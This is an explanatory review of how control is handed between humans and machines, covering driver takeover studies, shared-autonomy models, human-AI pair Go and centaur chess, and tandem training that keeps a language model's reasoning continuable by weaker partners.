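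For example, suppose the machine is driving and would do 6 units of harm over the next ten steps, while the human would do 4. Switching adds 0.5 to the human's total. If human control adds another 0.1 per step, that total is $4+1+0.5=5.5$, and the machine should hand over control. If it adds 0.2 per step, the total is 6.5, and the machine should keep driving.

The program that allocates control starts without data on how either driver behaves. It records what each one does in each kind of situation and what happens next. It then plans using the most favourable estimates consistent with its records. A driver it has rarely tried may therefore look promising and get control, which provides the missing data.

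Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues tested this on a simulated three-lane road with grass, stones and other cars. The machine had learned to drive on a road without traffic, and the simulated human misjudged the danger in each lane by a random amount. The program choosing between them learned to use the machine in light traffic and the human in heavy traffic. When there was no penalty for switching or for human control, it gave the human more turns in heavy traffic.

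This took many attempts. The experiments with one human and one machine ran for 20,000 short drives, and some early drives in effect tested the wrong driver. In a second experiment, ten simulated humans drove on similar roads, and the program pooled what it learned about the roads. It lost much less while learning than a standard method that treated each team separately. A company with many cars could pool data this way, but it would still have to learn each driver's habits from that driver.

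Like Straitouri and colleagues, Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues assume that switching doesn't change how people drive, though they acknowledge that this is often false. The cost $w_t$ can represent the effort of switching, but in their model the human's policy is the same in the first second after a handoff as ten minutes later.

### When a takeover is worth attempting

A takeover can also fail. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* includes this possibility in its Flip-Team model, in which either the human or the machine is in control. At each step, either party can do nothing or ask for control to change. The human has higher authority because only the human can try to take control without the other's agreement. If the machine has not asked to hand over, the attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the team incurs a penalty of $H$ either way.

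Let $D$ be the cost advantage of human control, meaning how much lower the team's remaining costs would be with the human in control. An attempt saves $pD$ on average, so it pays when

$$pD\ge H,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad D\ge\frac{H}{p}$$

If $H$ is 1, the advantage has to reach 2 when $p$ is 0.5, and 5 when $p$ is 0.2. A human who is unlikely to succeed should therefore put up with worse performance from the machine before trying to take over.

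The machine can make a takeover certain by asking to hand over at the same time, which costs a further $A$. An agreed handoff saves $D-H-A$, and it is better than an attempt without the machine's agreement when

$$D>\frac{A}{1-p}$$

Suppose $H$ and $A$ are both 1. When $p$ is 0.8, the human should act alone if the advantage is between 1.25 and 5, and the two should agree on a handoff if it is larger. When $p$ is 0.2, acting alone is never the best option, because an agreed handoff is worthwhile at an advantage of 2. In general, acting alone can be the best option only if $p$ is at least $H/(H+A)$. A machine that detects its own difficulties and asks for help is therefore most useful to a human who would probably fail to take over unaided.

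It is less clear what $p$ measures in a real operator. Banik and Hovakimyan, who developed the model, describe it as the human's inclination to intervene, which depends on factors such as trust and workload. But in their equations, $p$ applies after the human has decided to take over, so it is effectively the chance that the attempt succeeds. They propose estimating it from how often the human chooses to intervene. An operator who rarely intervenes because the machine rarely goes wrong would therefore get a low $p$. Following the rule would then mean avoiding takeovers, even if every attempt would succeed.

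Banik and Hovakimyan tested the model in a simulation in which a drone descends to a target height over three seconds. The simulated human corrects errors quickly but at a high cost, while the machine corrects them more slowly at a lower cost. They set $p$ by hand to 0.3 at the start, 0.7 during the main part of the descent and 0.4 near the end, and did not fit it to real operators.

| Rule | Total cost | Average number of switches | Time under human control |
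|---|---|---|---|
| Machine always in control | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Human always in control | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Human in control when the error is large | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |
| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |

Flip-Team's cost was 6% lower than with the human always in control and 11% lower than with the machine. (The paper's conclusion gives 35% and 47%, which does not match these results.)

Calling in the human whenever the error is large was the worst of the four rules. Banik and Hovakimyan blame unnecessary switches, although Flip-Team switched about twice as often. The timing of the switches may matter more than their number. In this model, the penalty for a switch grows with the square of the error, so doubling the error quadruples the penalty. A rule that waits for a large error therefore switches when the penalty is high. Whether real handoffs also get harder as the error grows depends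 on the task, but it is plausible for a driver who suddenly has to steer around an obstacle.

### How quickly drivers regain control

Research on automated cars provides the most data on how people take over from a machine. In a typical experiment, such as the one in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), a simulated car drives itself at 100 km/h while the person inside does a memory task. Seven seconds before the car would collide with something, it signals the person to take over. Those seven seconds are the time budget, and the takeover time is how long the person takes to start steering or braking.

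*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to resume control, almost all of them in simulators. The mean takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the means under different conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. People were 1.33 seconds slower if they had been holding a device such as a phone, and 1.00 second faster the second time they took over. They responded 1.41 seconds sooner to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual alert, though few studies compared them. People also took longer when they had more time to respond, so a slow response isn't always the fastest a driver could manage.

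Individual drivers vary even more than these averages suggest. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) describes simulator tests by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when nothing was urgent. At 100 km/h, a car travels 53 metres in the shorter time and 714 metres in the longer one. Eriksson and Stanton recommend that designers consider the whole range, not just the average.

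An average can hide the slowest drivers because takeover times are skewed, with most people fairly quick and a few very slow. If nine drivers need 2 seconds each and a tenth driver needs 9.2, their mean is 2.72 seconds. A budget of 7 seconds is more than twice the mean but still too short for the tenth driver.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles and finds recommended time budgets between 5 and 15 seconds for driver takeovers. It proposes that the car predict each driver's takeover time and add a buffer for the manoeuvre that follows. In the studies it compares, takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer 6.00 seconds. A budget can also be too long, because drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm.

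Some cars on the road give drivers almost no time to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real cars that reached the limits of their steering automation. The takeover request came an average of 0.56 seconds before the car left its lane in one case and 0.47 seconds before in the other. A driver who relied on the request would almost certainly have reacted too late to keep the car in its lane.

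### Driving after the handoff

Drivers who take back control need time to drive normally, even after they start to steer. *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors* divides the return to manual driving into three stages: one without control, one in which the driver oversteers, and a stable one. Takeover time covers little more than the first stage.

Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, analysed how 37 people drove in a simulator after the automation switched off. In one condition, it switched off after every six minutes of automated driving, and in the other, when the driver had looked away from the road for at least ten seconds. In both, drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their position in the lane, long enough for a car at the motorway speed limit to travel more than a kilometre. After the first ten seconds or so, they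 steered more steadily if the automation had switched off at regular intervals.

Drivers who could predict the handoff may have prepared for it. But in the other condition, the handoff happened when drivers were looking away, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of surprise from that of inattention. Taking control away from the machine because the human isn't paying attention gives control to someone who isn't ready for it. Still, by the third time the automation switched off, about half of these drivers had learned to keep it on by paying attention.

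Other experiments found a faster recovery. In Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024), *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, speed and steering became stable after eight to ten seconds on a simulated city road, although drivers' heart rate and skin conductance took longer to settle. The paper also cites three experiments by Kim and colleagues, in which drivers said "stable" when they felt fully able to drive. The average times were 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds. The studies use different roads and measures of stability, so no single figure for recovery would be reliable.

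### Handing over in difficulty

An AI that hands over when it gets into difficulty needs to compare its own chances with those of a person who has only just returned to the task. Let $r$ be the probability that the person is ready in time. Let $q_1$ be their chance of handling the situation if they are ready, $q_0$ their chance if they are late, and $q_{AI}$ the AI's chance if it carries on. Handing over is better when

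$$r\,q_1+(1-r)\,q_0>q_{AI}$$

Suppose the AI has an 85% chance of avoiding a crash. A driver who is ready in time would have a 99% chance, and a driver who is late would have a 20% chance. The AI should hand over control if the driver has more than an 82% chance of being ready in time. If nine drivers in ten are ready within the time budget, as in the example above, handing over raises the chance of avoiding the crash from 85% to 91%.

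That calculation assumes that a driver who has just taken over drives as well as one who has been driving throughout. If the chance falls from 99% to 90% because the driver is still oversteering, handing over lowers the overall chance to 83%, and the AI should keep driving. The AI will also tend to ask for help in situations that people find hard, so a person's average performance is a poor guide to how they will do when it asks.

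The AI can improve these chances before it hands over, for example by slowing a car down. If the car is 194 metres from an obstacle, the driver has seven seconds at 100 km/h and 14 seconds at 50 km/h. The AI is again adapting to its partner, using its last turn to leave a situation the human can handle. To do this, it has to recognize the difficulty early, and an overconfident AI will use up the time the human needed.

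In many shared tasks, the human has more time to take back control than a driver does. A chess position stays the same while the player studies it, and a programmer can read a half-finished file before continuing it. A slow return in these tasks causes a delay rather than a crash, so the takeover times for drivers do not apply directly. The drop in performance is more likely to carry over, because the human still has to understand a situation that someone else created. The extra time doesn't help if the chess clock is running or the programmer approves the file without reading it.

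### Learning when to ask for help

A robot can waste its supervisor's time by asking for help too often, or fail before help arrives by asking too late. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that learns when to ask from records of how helpful earlier interventions were and how much progress it made alone. It asks when help is likely to improve the outcome, considering both its own difficulties and the human's likely contribution. In simulation and a study with a physical robot, this reduced unnecessary alerts and gave novices better support without making experts perform worse.

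Waiting for the human to notice a problem is not a reliable alternative. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised simulated robots during training and intervened when they thought a robot was failing or making too little progress. They tended to step in when progress had stalled, but their corrective actions were better than the robot's only 51.8% to 69.9% of the time. A takeover can still help when any change would get a stuck robot moving again, but the program should not treat every human action as a good example to learn from.

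The best allocation also changes as the machine improves. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a system that chooses between a robot's learned policy and two kinds of automatic assistance, and updates its estimate of each during training. In a ring-transfer task, the policy at first failed every test on its own, and the system gave it 35.78% of the control. By the end of training, it succeeded in 88.33% of tests on its own and had 90.51% of the control. A fixed rule based on the policy's early performance would have kept assigning control to assistance that was no longer needed. Across five tasks, the system succeeded in 89.67% of attempts, with people intervening for only 0.77% of the time.

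### Yielding as soon as the operator moves

A machine can also leave the decision to the human and make taking over as easy as possible. In Flip-Team's terms, this raises $p$ towards 1 and lowers the part of $H$ that comes from operating the controls. *Earth to Moon Bilateral Teleoperation for Lunar Assembly* (Dinc, Heidersberger and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that carries out learned assembly skills by itself but yields as soon as an operator on Earth moves the input device. The operator doesn't have to press a button or wait for the robot to accept the takeover.

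Strictly, this is shared control, because the software adds the operator's and the robot's commands together. But it gives the operator's command more weight the more strongly they move the device, so the robot has full control when the operator does nothing and nearly none when they make a large movement. A filter smooths the change so the arm doesn't jerk when control passes.

An easy takeover removes the effort of switching, but the operator still can't intervene immediately because a signal takes about three seconds to travel to the Moon and back through the communication system. If the arm is moving towards the wrong place at 5 centimetres per second, it will travel another 15 centimetres between when the camera records the mistake and when the correction arrives.

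The delay may also cause the operator to give back control by accident. The robot's own skill takes over again when the operator holds still, which an operator might do only to wait for the late picture. Dinc and colleagues provide a separate mode for failures, in which the operator controls the arm directly and can finish the task. They have run the system on a test site with an artificial three-second delay, but have not yet measured how well people perform with it.

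## What the records of human-computer chess and Go show

In pair Go, partners take turns making moves in a fixed order, so they never have to decide who acts next. On 26 May 2017, at a Go summit in Wuzhen, China, two professionals played a pair Go game against each other, each partnered with a copy of DeepMind's AlphaGo. This is the best-known case of strong players alternating control with a much stronger AI. People and engines have worked together in chess for far longer, but the human usually chooses every move and uses the engine only for advice.

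### The pair Go game in Wuzhen

Gu Li, an eight-time world champion, played Black with one copy of AlphaGo against Lian Xiao, who held two Chinese titles and played White with another copy. Gu Li moved first, then Lian Xiao, then Black's AlphaGo, then White's. The game lasted 220 moves, so each of the four made 55. The partners were not allowed to discuss their plans, according to CGTN's *What happens when AlphaGo becomes a human Go player's teammate?* (2017).

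AlphaGo was far stronger than any human partner it could have had. At the 2017 Future of Go Summit, it won all three of its games against Ke Jie, the world's top player, and beat a team of five world champions who could consult each other on every move.

The pair game slowed down about 20 minutes in. Both copies of AlphaGo were making moves that broke with Go tradition, and after about 30 stones, seven or eight from each player, both men stopped to think for a long time. CGTN reports that the pace fell to about a tenth of its earlier speed. Lian used up his hour of thinking time and then had one minute for each move, while AlphaGo had no difficulty keeping within its time.

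The American Go Association's *AlphaGo Pair and Team Go wrap up* (2017), adapted from a DeepMind report, describes a smoother collaboration, in which the partners agreed with each other's moves but sometimes surprised each other. Both accounts can be true, because a professional may accept that a partner's move is good and still need ten minutes to work out how to continue from it.

Those ten minutes count against the move. If AlphaGo rated its moves as it did in ordinary games, the ratings were based on AlphaGo also playing the follow-ups, and they did not account for the time its partner would spend on each surprising move. In its published remarks on the event, DeepMind did not mention any change to AlphaGo for playing with a human partner.

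White won by resignation. CGTN gives much of the credit to Lian, who found a weakness on the left side of the board and threatened to capture a large group of black stones. AlphaGo made every other White move, so it is hard to know how much of the attack was Lian's.

The result gives almost no evidence of how strong such a pair is. Both teams had the same program, so the game could at most compare Gu Li with Lian Xiao, and one game is too few even for that. A game against AlphaGo playing alone would have been more informative. The pair would presumably have lost, because a much weaker player would have chosen half of its moves.

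### The report that AlphaGo wanted to resign

Black's AlphaGo reportedly proposed to resign after move 198, and Gu Li refused. Google (2017) mentions only that Gu Li and AlphaGo eventually resigned, and CGTN doesn't mention a disagreement either. The order of play makes the report plausible. Black's AlphaGo made moves 3, 7, 11 and so on, so it was due to play move 199, and the game ended after move 220, when it was Gu Li's turn.

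If it is true, Gu Li had a reasonable case for playing on. Go programs usually resign when their estimated chance of winning falls below a set level. An estimate based on AlphaGo's own standard of play would be too low if a human with one minute per move was making half of the opponent's moves. Black's side had a human too, and in this game Black's 11 further moves didn't help. Still, resigning only saves time, and it takes away all the partner's remaining turns, which is a good reason to require both partners to agree.

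*AlphaGo's next move* (Hassabis and Silver, 2017) announced that the summit was AlphaGo's last match event, so the program did not play pair Go again. Hassabis and Silver valued pair Go as a way for people to find new ideas with an AI, and Gu Li also expected to learn from AlphaGo's surprising moves. Learning from an AI partner is a separate benefit from winning more games. There appears to be no published series of human-AI pair games long enough to measure how well such teams play.

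### Centaur chess

In advanced chess, also called centaur chess, a human player consults an engine during the game and then decides on the move, which is closer to taking advice than to alternating control.

Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, introduced the format in June 1998 with a six-game match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. Each player had an hour per game and the engine Fritz 5. They could consult a database of past games only in the third and fourth games. The match ended 3–3. Kasparov later recalled beating Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, and thought the engines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Ten games can't establish that, but the explanation makes sense, because being better at avoiding tactical mistakes matters much less when both players have an engine to catch them.

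From 2005 to 2008, a series of online "freestyle" tournaments opened the format to anyone. Entrants could play alone or in teams, with any engines and computers, for prizes totalling 132,000 euros. Grandmasters entered the first tournament with their own engines, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it using three computers at once.

In the 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov concluded from this that a weak human with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone, and even to a strong human with a machine and a worse process. The idea spread beyond chess. In 2016 the US deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, used the centaur as a model for how soldiers and machines should fight together.

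### What the amateurs' win shows

Kasparov's conclusion combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that skill at working with engines can matter more than skill at chess. The amateurs' win supports this, but the tournament did not control for differences in the teams' computers, engines and opening preparation, and one team would have won even if all were equally good. The amateurs did not win any of the seven later tournaments in the series.

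Better evidence comes from players who won repeatedly. Eros Riccio won the last of these tournaments, two editions of a separate freestyle cup and another event in 2008. He also led a ranking of centaur players based on results from 2005 to 2013. Luck is unlikely to explain this record, although better hardware could have contributed.

*Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same chess players' results in conventional, centaur and engine tournaments. In engine tournaments, people prepare the software but the engine chooses the moves. Some players did consistently better with engines than others, but this ability was unrelated, or even negatively related, to their ability at ordinary chess. A negative relation may arise because strong players trust their own judgement more and overrule the engine when they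 shouldn't.

The second claim, that a human with a machine beats a strong computer alone, does not follow from these results. Some centaurs could be reliably better than others even if all of them would do just as well by always playing the engine's first choice. The better ones might succeed by buying a faster computer, preparing a good opening or not overriding the engine.

The amateurs' use of three computers further complicates the comparison. A person who picks among several engines' suggestions may well do better than any single engine. Measuring what the person adds would also require testing a simple program that picks among the same suggestions, for example by majority vote. Without that test, some of the success credited to the "process" may be due to the extra engines.

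The other tournaments in the series also suggest that machines and software mattered a great deal. The entry of Hydra, a purpose-built chess computer, won the second. Vasik Rajlich, who wrote Rybka, one of the strongest engines of the period, won the third and the sixth.

By 2013, the economist Tyler Cowen and others found it hard to see any major advantage for centaurs over engines alone. In a 2017 freestyle tournament, an engine finished first and the best centaur third, though this was only one event and the entrants' hardware may have differed. Kasparov was still confident in 2017 that a centaur with the right operator could outperform the best machines. In 2018 the writer James Bridle went further and claimed that an average player with an average computer could beat the most sophisticated supercomputer, although the best evidence for that claim was by then more than ten years old.

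### Correspondence chess after the engines improved

Human help should be most valuable when people have plenty of time to think. In correspondence chess, players take days or weeks over a move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows them to use engines. Its world championship finals are therefore a long record of what careful people achieve with the best software they can get.

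*Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes how correspondence chess changed for someone who won the world championship. The champion of the 5th final, in the 1960s, had 12 more wins than losses. The ICCF's results tables give the winners' scores for two later finals, *World Championship 24 Final* and *World Championship 29 Final*.

| Final | Played | Champion | Wins minus losses |
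|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 1965–1968 | Hans Berliner | 12 |
| 24th | 2009–2011 | Marjan Šemrl | 6 |
| 29th | 2015–2018 | Aleksandr Dronov | 3 |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | Jon Edwards | 2 |

Even the last figure overstates how easy it was to win. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) explains that Edwards won one of his two games because his opponent apparently made a clerical error when entering a move. The other win came against someone who seems to have forfeited nearly all their games. Of the other 120 games in that final, only one was won in the ordinary way. Edwards spent thousands of hours trying to win another game but only drew it.

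Not long before, people could still find moves that engines missed. In one of Edwards's earlier games, a published opening guide recommended castling, which led to an endgame with an extra pawn for White. The engines of the time rated the extra pawn highly, but the endgame was a draw because Black could block White's progress on the dark squares. Edwards moved a rook instead, kept the rooks on the board and reached a winning endgame. The engines did not search far enough ahead to distinguish the drawn endgame from the winning one.

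In 2017, Edwards beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with a new move that seemed to lose a piece. A short engine search rejected it, and it became clear that White had a winning reply only after several more moves. Edwards describes the move as inspired by a human and confirmed by a computer, which is how a centaur was supposed to work.

Both ideas came from preparation before the game, and the winner could use each only once. They depended on the opponent's engine having the same blind spot. Such blind spots became rarer as engines improved, and better databases made opponents harder to surprise.

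In the 32nd final, Edwards tried a different approach against Sergey Osipov. White could move pieces behind a fixed wall of pawns for a very long time, so Edwards made a four-step plan to tempt Black into pushing a pawn to a bad square. By Edwards's count, getting Black to push it one square took 37 moves. Forcing the next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50. Edwards had to try something else, and the game was drawn.

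Edwards thinks such long manoeuvres may be the main hope humans have left, but they are of little use if they take longer than the rules allow.

### The 33rd final

The 33rd final, which ran from 2022 to 2025, ended with ten joint champions. A commenter in the Lichess forum thread *ELO rating* counted 126 draws and no decisive games. That count has not been confirmed against the federation's own table, and not every game can have been drawn, because then all the players would have finished level, and there were more than ten of them.

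One player may have dropped out, which would reconcile the two figures. If 17 people each play all the others once, there are $17\times 16/2=136$ games, ten more than the commenter counted. If one player left with ten games unfinished and those ten opponents each got a win by default, the ten would finish half a point ahead of everyone else and share the title. *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (Williamson, 2023) raised the possibility of a withdrawal in November 2023, when the final had produced 55 draws. Williamson had just met an opponent in another final who had let the clock run out in most games.

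If this is what happened, the world title depended entirely on who still had a game in progress against the right person.

### Two readings of the draws

The most obvious explanation for so many draws is that humans no longer add anything. In the Lichess thread, one player cited a decisive game from a recent qualifier as evidence that engines can still improve. Another replied that the losing move was a blunder that even the website's weak built-in engine spotted at once. On this view, the human caused the loss by interfering, and the rare decisive games happen because people make their engines' play worse.

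The other interpretation is that people do contribute, but their contribution doesn't show up in the results because the games are drawn. Chess is probably a draw with best play, so once both sides avoid serious mistakes, further skill doesn't change the score. Some players in the thread think human guidance is still essential, especially in the opening, where an engine may not search far enough ahead to find the consequences of a choice.

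These finals don't show which reading is right, because every player is a human working with an engine. Even if human help were worth a lot, it would help both sides about equally and cancel out, as the two copies of AlphaGo did in Wuzhen.

A comparison with unaided engines would help, but it would need many games. Suppose an engine alone would lose one game in 100 at this level and draw the rest, and a human partner would turn each loss into a draw. The win share would then rise from 49.5% to 50%, worth about 3.5 rating points. Detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power would take about 780 games with human help and another 780 without, whereas a 17-player final has 136 games.

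One commenter proposed a simple version of the experiment, which was to enter the federation's tournaments, give Stockfish three minutes per move and play whatever move it selected. The commenter expected only draws, but knew of nobody willing to try it. A long run of draws would show that a player can get the same results with almost no human judgement, though the best players' judgement might still help them do better in harder positions.

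Engine tournaments already create such positions. The organizers of the Top Chess Engine Championship start games from risky, unbalanced openings and have the engines play each opening from both sides. According to the thread, they look for positions in which White is about equally likely to win or draw. An engine that understands the position slightly better can then win with White and draw with Black. Similar matches between centaurs and unaided engines, on equal hardware, would test human help in positions where it could affect the result.

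### Testing for synergy

A human-AI team shows synergy if it does better than either member alone. The test therefore needs three scores from the same task under the same conditions: $H$ for the human alone, $A$ for the AI alone and $T$ for the team. Two differences then answer different questions:

$$\text{benefit to the human}=T-H,\qquad \text{synergy}=T-\max(H,A)$$

Suppose a club player wins 10% of games against a certain opponent, an engine wins 80%, and the two together win 75%. The player gains 65 percentage points by working with the engine, but the synergy is −5 points. Reporting only $H$ and $T$ would make the team look very successful, even though the engine wins more often alone.

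Choosing the better member after seeing the scores makes the test slightly too strict. If the human and the AI are equally good and each measured score has a standard error of 3 points, the higher score will on average be about 1.7 points above their true level. A team with a small real advantage could then appear to have none. This matters little when one member is much stronger, because random error will hardly ever change which score is higher.

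None of the famous centaur results provides all three scores. The León match had no unaided games under the same conditions. Some engines played alone in the freestyle tournaments, but they were not the same engines on the same computers that the teams used. The correspondence finals compare only $T$ with $T$.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how humans alone, AI alone and human-AI teams performed. The teams did better than humans alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or the AI alone.

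The average hides a difference that depends on which partner was stronger. Combining humans and AI tended to improve on the human's result when the human alone did better, but to worsen the AI's result when the AI alone did better. Teams also had less favourable results on tasks that involved making decisions than on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image.

In most of these experiments, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision, so they resemble centaur chess more than pair Go. The AI systems are also old now. Better AI would not necessarily produce synergy, because it raises $A$ as well as $T$. If the pattern in the meta-analysis holds, stronger AI should make synergy harder to achieve, unless people also get better at knowing when not to intervene.

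Later experiments have found large gains where neither partner could do the whole task. In the SAPS tests on a real robot arm, synergy was about 43 percentage points when people could take over from the model. With Assistron, synergy in the share of steps completed was −5 points, because novices rarely failed with the joystick alone.

Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, classified 84 groups of chess studies from 2023 to 2026 by kind of player, kind of reasoning and measure of success. They found that most of the work is about judging positions and choosing moves, and much less is about human-AI collaboration. They also warn that better play with AI is not by itself evidence of synergy. Nobody independently repeated their classification of the whole collection, so the boundaries between categories depend partly on their judgement.

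Strict rotation is a harder test than centaur chess. A centaur can match the engine by accepting every move it suggests, whereas the human in pair Go must make half of the team's moves, even when the AI's would have been much better. If people with days to think and the option of accepting every engine move can no longer improve on a chess engine, a pair that must alternate is unlikely to do so at chess. The pair might still do much better than the human alone, and how much better depends on whether the engine leaves positions the human can play.

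## Language models that take turns with weaker models and with people

Training can teach a chess engine to leave positions that its partner can play. A language model instead leaves an unfinished text, which its partner must understand before continuing it. This can be difficult, because models trained only to get the final answer right may develop ways of reasoning that nobody else uses. Jiao and colleagues give the example of GPT-6 Astra, which plans in an algebraic shorthand it invented while solving the puzzle games of the ARC-AGI-3 test.

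### Writing an answer with a weaker model

West and colleagues adapted tandem training from team chess. They call a strong model's reasoning intelligible to a weaker model if the weaker model can take over at random points without spoiling the solution, a property known as handoff robustness. One of their examples is a proof of the formula for the sum of the first $n$ whole numbers. A strong model might begin by defining an infinite power series, which can lead to a correct proof, but many readers would be unable to continue from there. If it begins by checking the formula for $n=1$, the next step of a proof by induction is much easier to find.

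In tandem training, the senior and the junior write each answer together. Both models read the question and the answer so far and propose the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The program keeps the proposal of the model in control. Before each new word, a fair coin flip determines which model has control. Once the answer is complete, a program checks the final number. If it is right, an update makes the senior more likely to write such an answer again but leaves the junior unchanged. If it is wrong, the program discards the answer.

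This affects the senior's style. For example, a compact notation might lead to a correct answer 60% of the time if the senior continues from it, but only 20% of the time if the junior does, while plain wording succeeds 55% of the time with the senior and 45% with the junior. A senior that trains alone will learn the notation. If one coin toss decides who continues, the notation succeeds 40% of the time and the plain wording 50%, so tandem training favours the plain wording.

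### A notation that disappeared

West and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, a collection of 8,792 grade-school arithmetic problems. The senior was a version of Llama 2 trained on the collection's sample solutions. Those solutions repeat each calculation between double angle brackets, and the senior did the same in 99% of its answers. The junior was the ordinary chat version, which doesn't use the brackets. Working alone, the senior solved 39% of the test problems and the junior 24%.

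Within 20 updates of tandem training, the senior completely stopped using the brackets. When West and colleagues trained it in the same way without a junior, it kept using them in 99% of its answers, so the change came from the junior's participation.

The senior's accuracy had dropped to 33% by then. It later fell further, though it mostly stayed above the junior's. The partnership may not have caused the drop, because accuracy also fell, from 40% to 34%, when the senior trained alone. West and colleagues suspect the cause is their simple training method, which discards wrong answers and so gives the senior more and more practice on easy problems. They avoided most of the loss by also training on wrong answers and giving the junior's words less weight.

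In other tests, the junior wrote in German, French, Bulgarian or Serbian. The senior stopped writing in English within 80 updates when the junior wrote in Bulgarian, and within 50 updates for the other three languages.

The senior clearly adopts the junior's habits, but this doesn't always make its answers easier for people to read. The brackets were never a serious obstacle, since they only repeat a sum that is already there. Someone who reads only English would understand less of the senior's answers after it had trained with the Serbian junior. Part of the change may also be imitation, because each update in the main experiments made the whole successful answer more likely, including the words the junior had written.

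### Keeping the gains when a weaker model joins in

Jiao and colleagues removed this direct imitation by updating the senior only on its own words. They also moved to competition mathematics, which requires much longer reasoning. They used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model with four billion parameters, for both roles. The two copies were identical at first, and the senior gradually became stronger because only it was trained.

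The program again tossed the coin at word boundaries. Tossing it only at the ends of sentences would have let the senior keep control by never ending one, and tossing it at every token could have switched models in the middle of a word. In mathematics, a long formula may contain no word boundary, so the program also tossed the coin after 32 tokens without one.

For the test, the senior and the junior took strict turns, each writing one reasoning step. Jiao and colleagues counted a problem as solved if at least one of four attempts was right, and calculated

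$$\text{handoff robustness}=\frac{\text{score with the junior}}{\text{senior's score alone}}$$

They compared tandem training with ordinary reinforcement learning and with a version that penalizes the senior for choosing words the junior would be unlikely to choose.

| Training of the senior | Score alone | Score with the junior | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.6% | 52.4% | 94.3% |
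| Ordinary, with a weak penalty | 55.2% | 52.1% | 94.3% |
| Ordinary, with a strong penalty | 50.2% | 49.2% | 98.0% |
| Tandem | 54.9% | 54.7% | 99.8% |

The share kept is a poor measure by itself, because a weaker senior has less performance to lose. The strong penalty raises the share to 98.0%, but the pair then solves fewer problems than with any other method. Tandem training also raises the share, and the senior still performs about as well alone as it does after ordinary training.

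When working with the junior, the tandem-trained senior solved a modest 2.3 percentage points more of the problems than the ordinary senior did. A statistical test on three of the four problem sets found a significant advantage. The lead over eight attempts was 1.6 points when a coin flip determined which model wrote each step, and 3.1 points when the models strictly alternated.

### Continuing a solution without understanding it

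Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that a junior can help reach the right answer without understanding the senior's reasoning. The junior may ignore what the senior wrote and work out the rest for itself, or make a mistake that the senior corrects on its next turn.

They also measured how well the junior could predict the senior's words. The typical probability the junior gave each token was 88.8% after tandem training and 87.9% after ordinary training. The difference was concentrated in steps that make sense only given earlier ones, such as "So L=3 works", and there was almost no difference for steps that could stand alone.

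The tandem-trained senior also used more linking phrases, such as "This gives", while the ordinary senior used more headings and bold labels. Linking phrases probably help people too, but a reader can predict the next phrase without understanding why the step is valid. Neither West and colleagues nor Jiao and colleagues tested human readers.

The junior is also an imperfect stand-in for a person. In the mathematics experiment, it was an earlier copy of the senior, with the same vocabulary and most of the same habits. It could take in thousands of tokens at once, whereas a person might lose track halfway through a text that long. A text that suits the junior could still be unreadable to a student.

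The test can also be too strict. Many people can follow each line of a proof but could not have found the next one. Tandem training discourages steps that the partner can't continue from, even if the partner could have checked them. For someone who supervises an AI, checking may be the more important skill. Researchers could test this directly by planting a mistake in half-finished solutions and counting how often people find it after each kind of training.

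Jiao and colleagues would like to use juniors that match people of a given skill. The Maia engines do this for chess, but the researchers say nothing comparable exists for language models in general.

### When each partner knows only half

Both models in tandem training see the whole problem. Partners in ordinary work often know different things, so they also have to exchange information. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, used small mazes to test how well 32 language models do this. Each partner gets a copy of the maze with about half the squares hidden, but the two copies together show the whole maze. The models take turns writing messages and have to agree on every move, so they control the moves jointly.

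The score is $(a-b)/a$, where $a$ is the length of the shortest route and $b$ is the remaining distance to the goal from the last valid position. If the shortest route is 8 steps, a pair that gets stuck 2 steps from the goal scores 0.75.

Most of the models did significantly worse with a copy of themselves than alone. Some failures were simple misunderstandings. In one game, a model gave positions as row and column, and its copy read them as column and row. The mix-up was not obvious at first because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same in both systems.

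The score also depended on which model wrote the first message. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 together when o3 began and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. In one example, o3 began by setting out a coordinate system, giving the starting position and asking for the missing squares. When GPT-4.1 mini began, o3 partly copied its partner's vaguer style.

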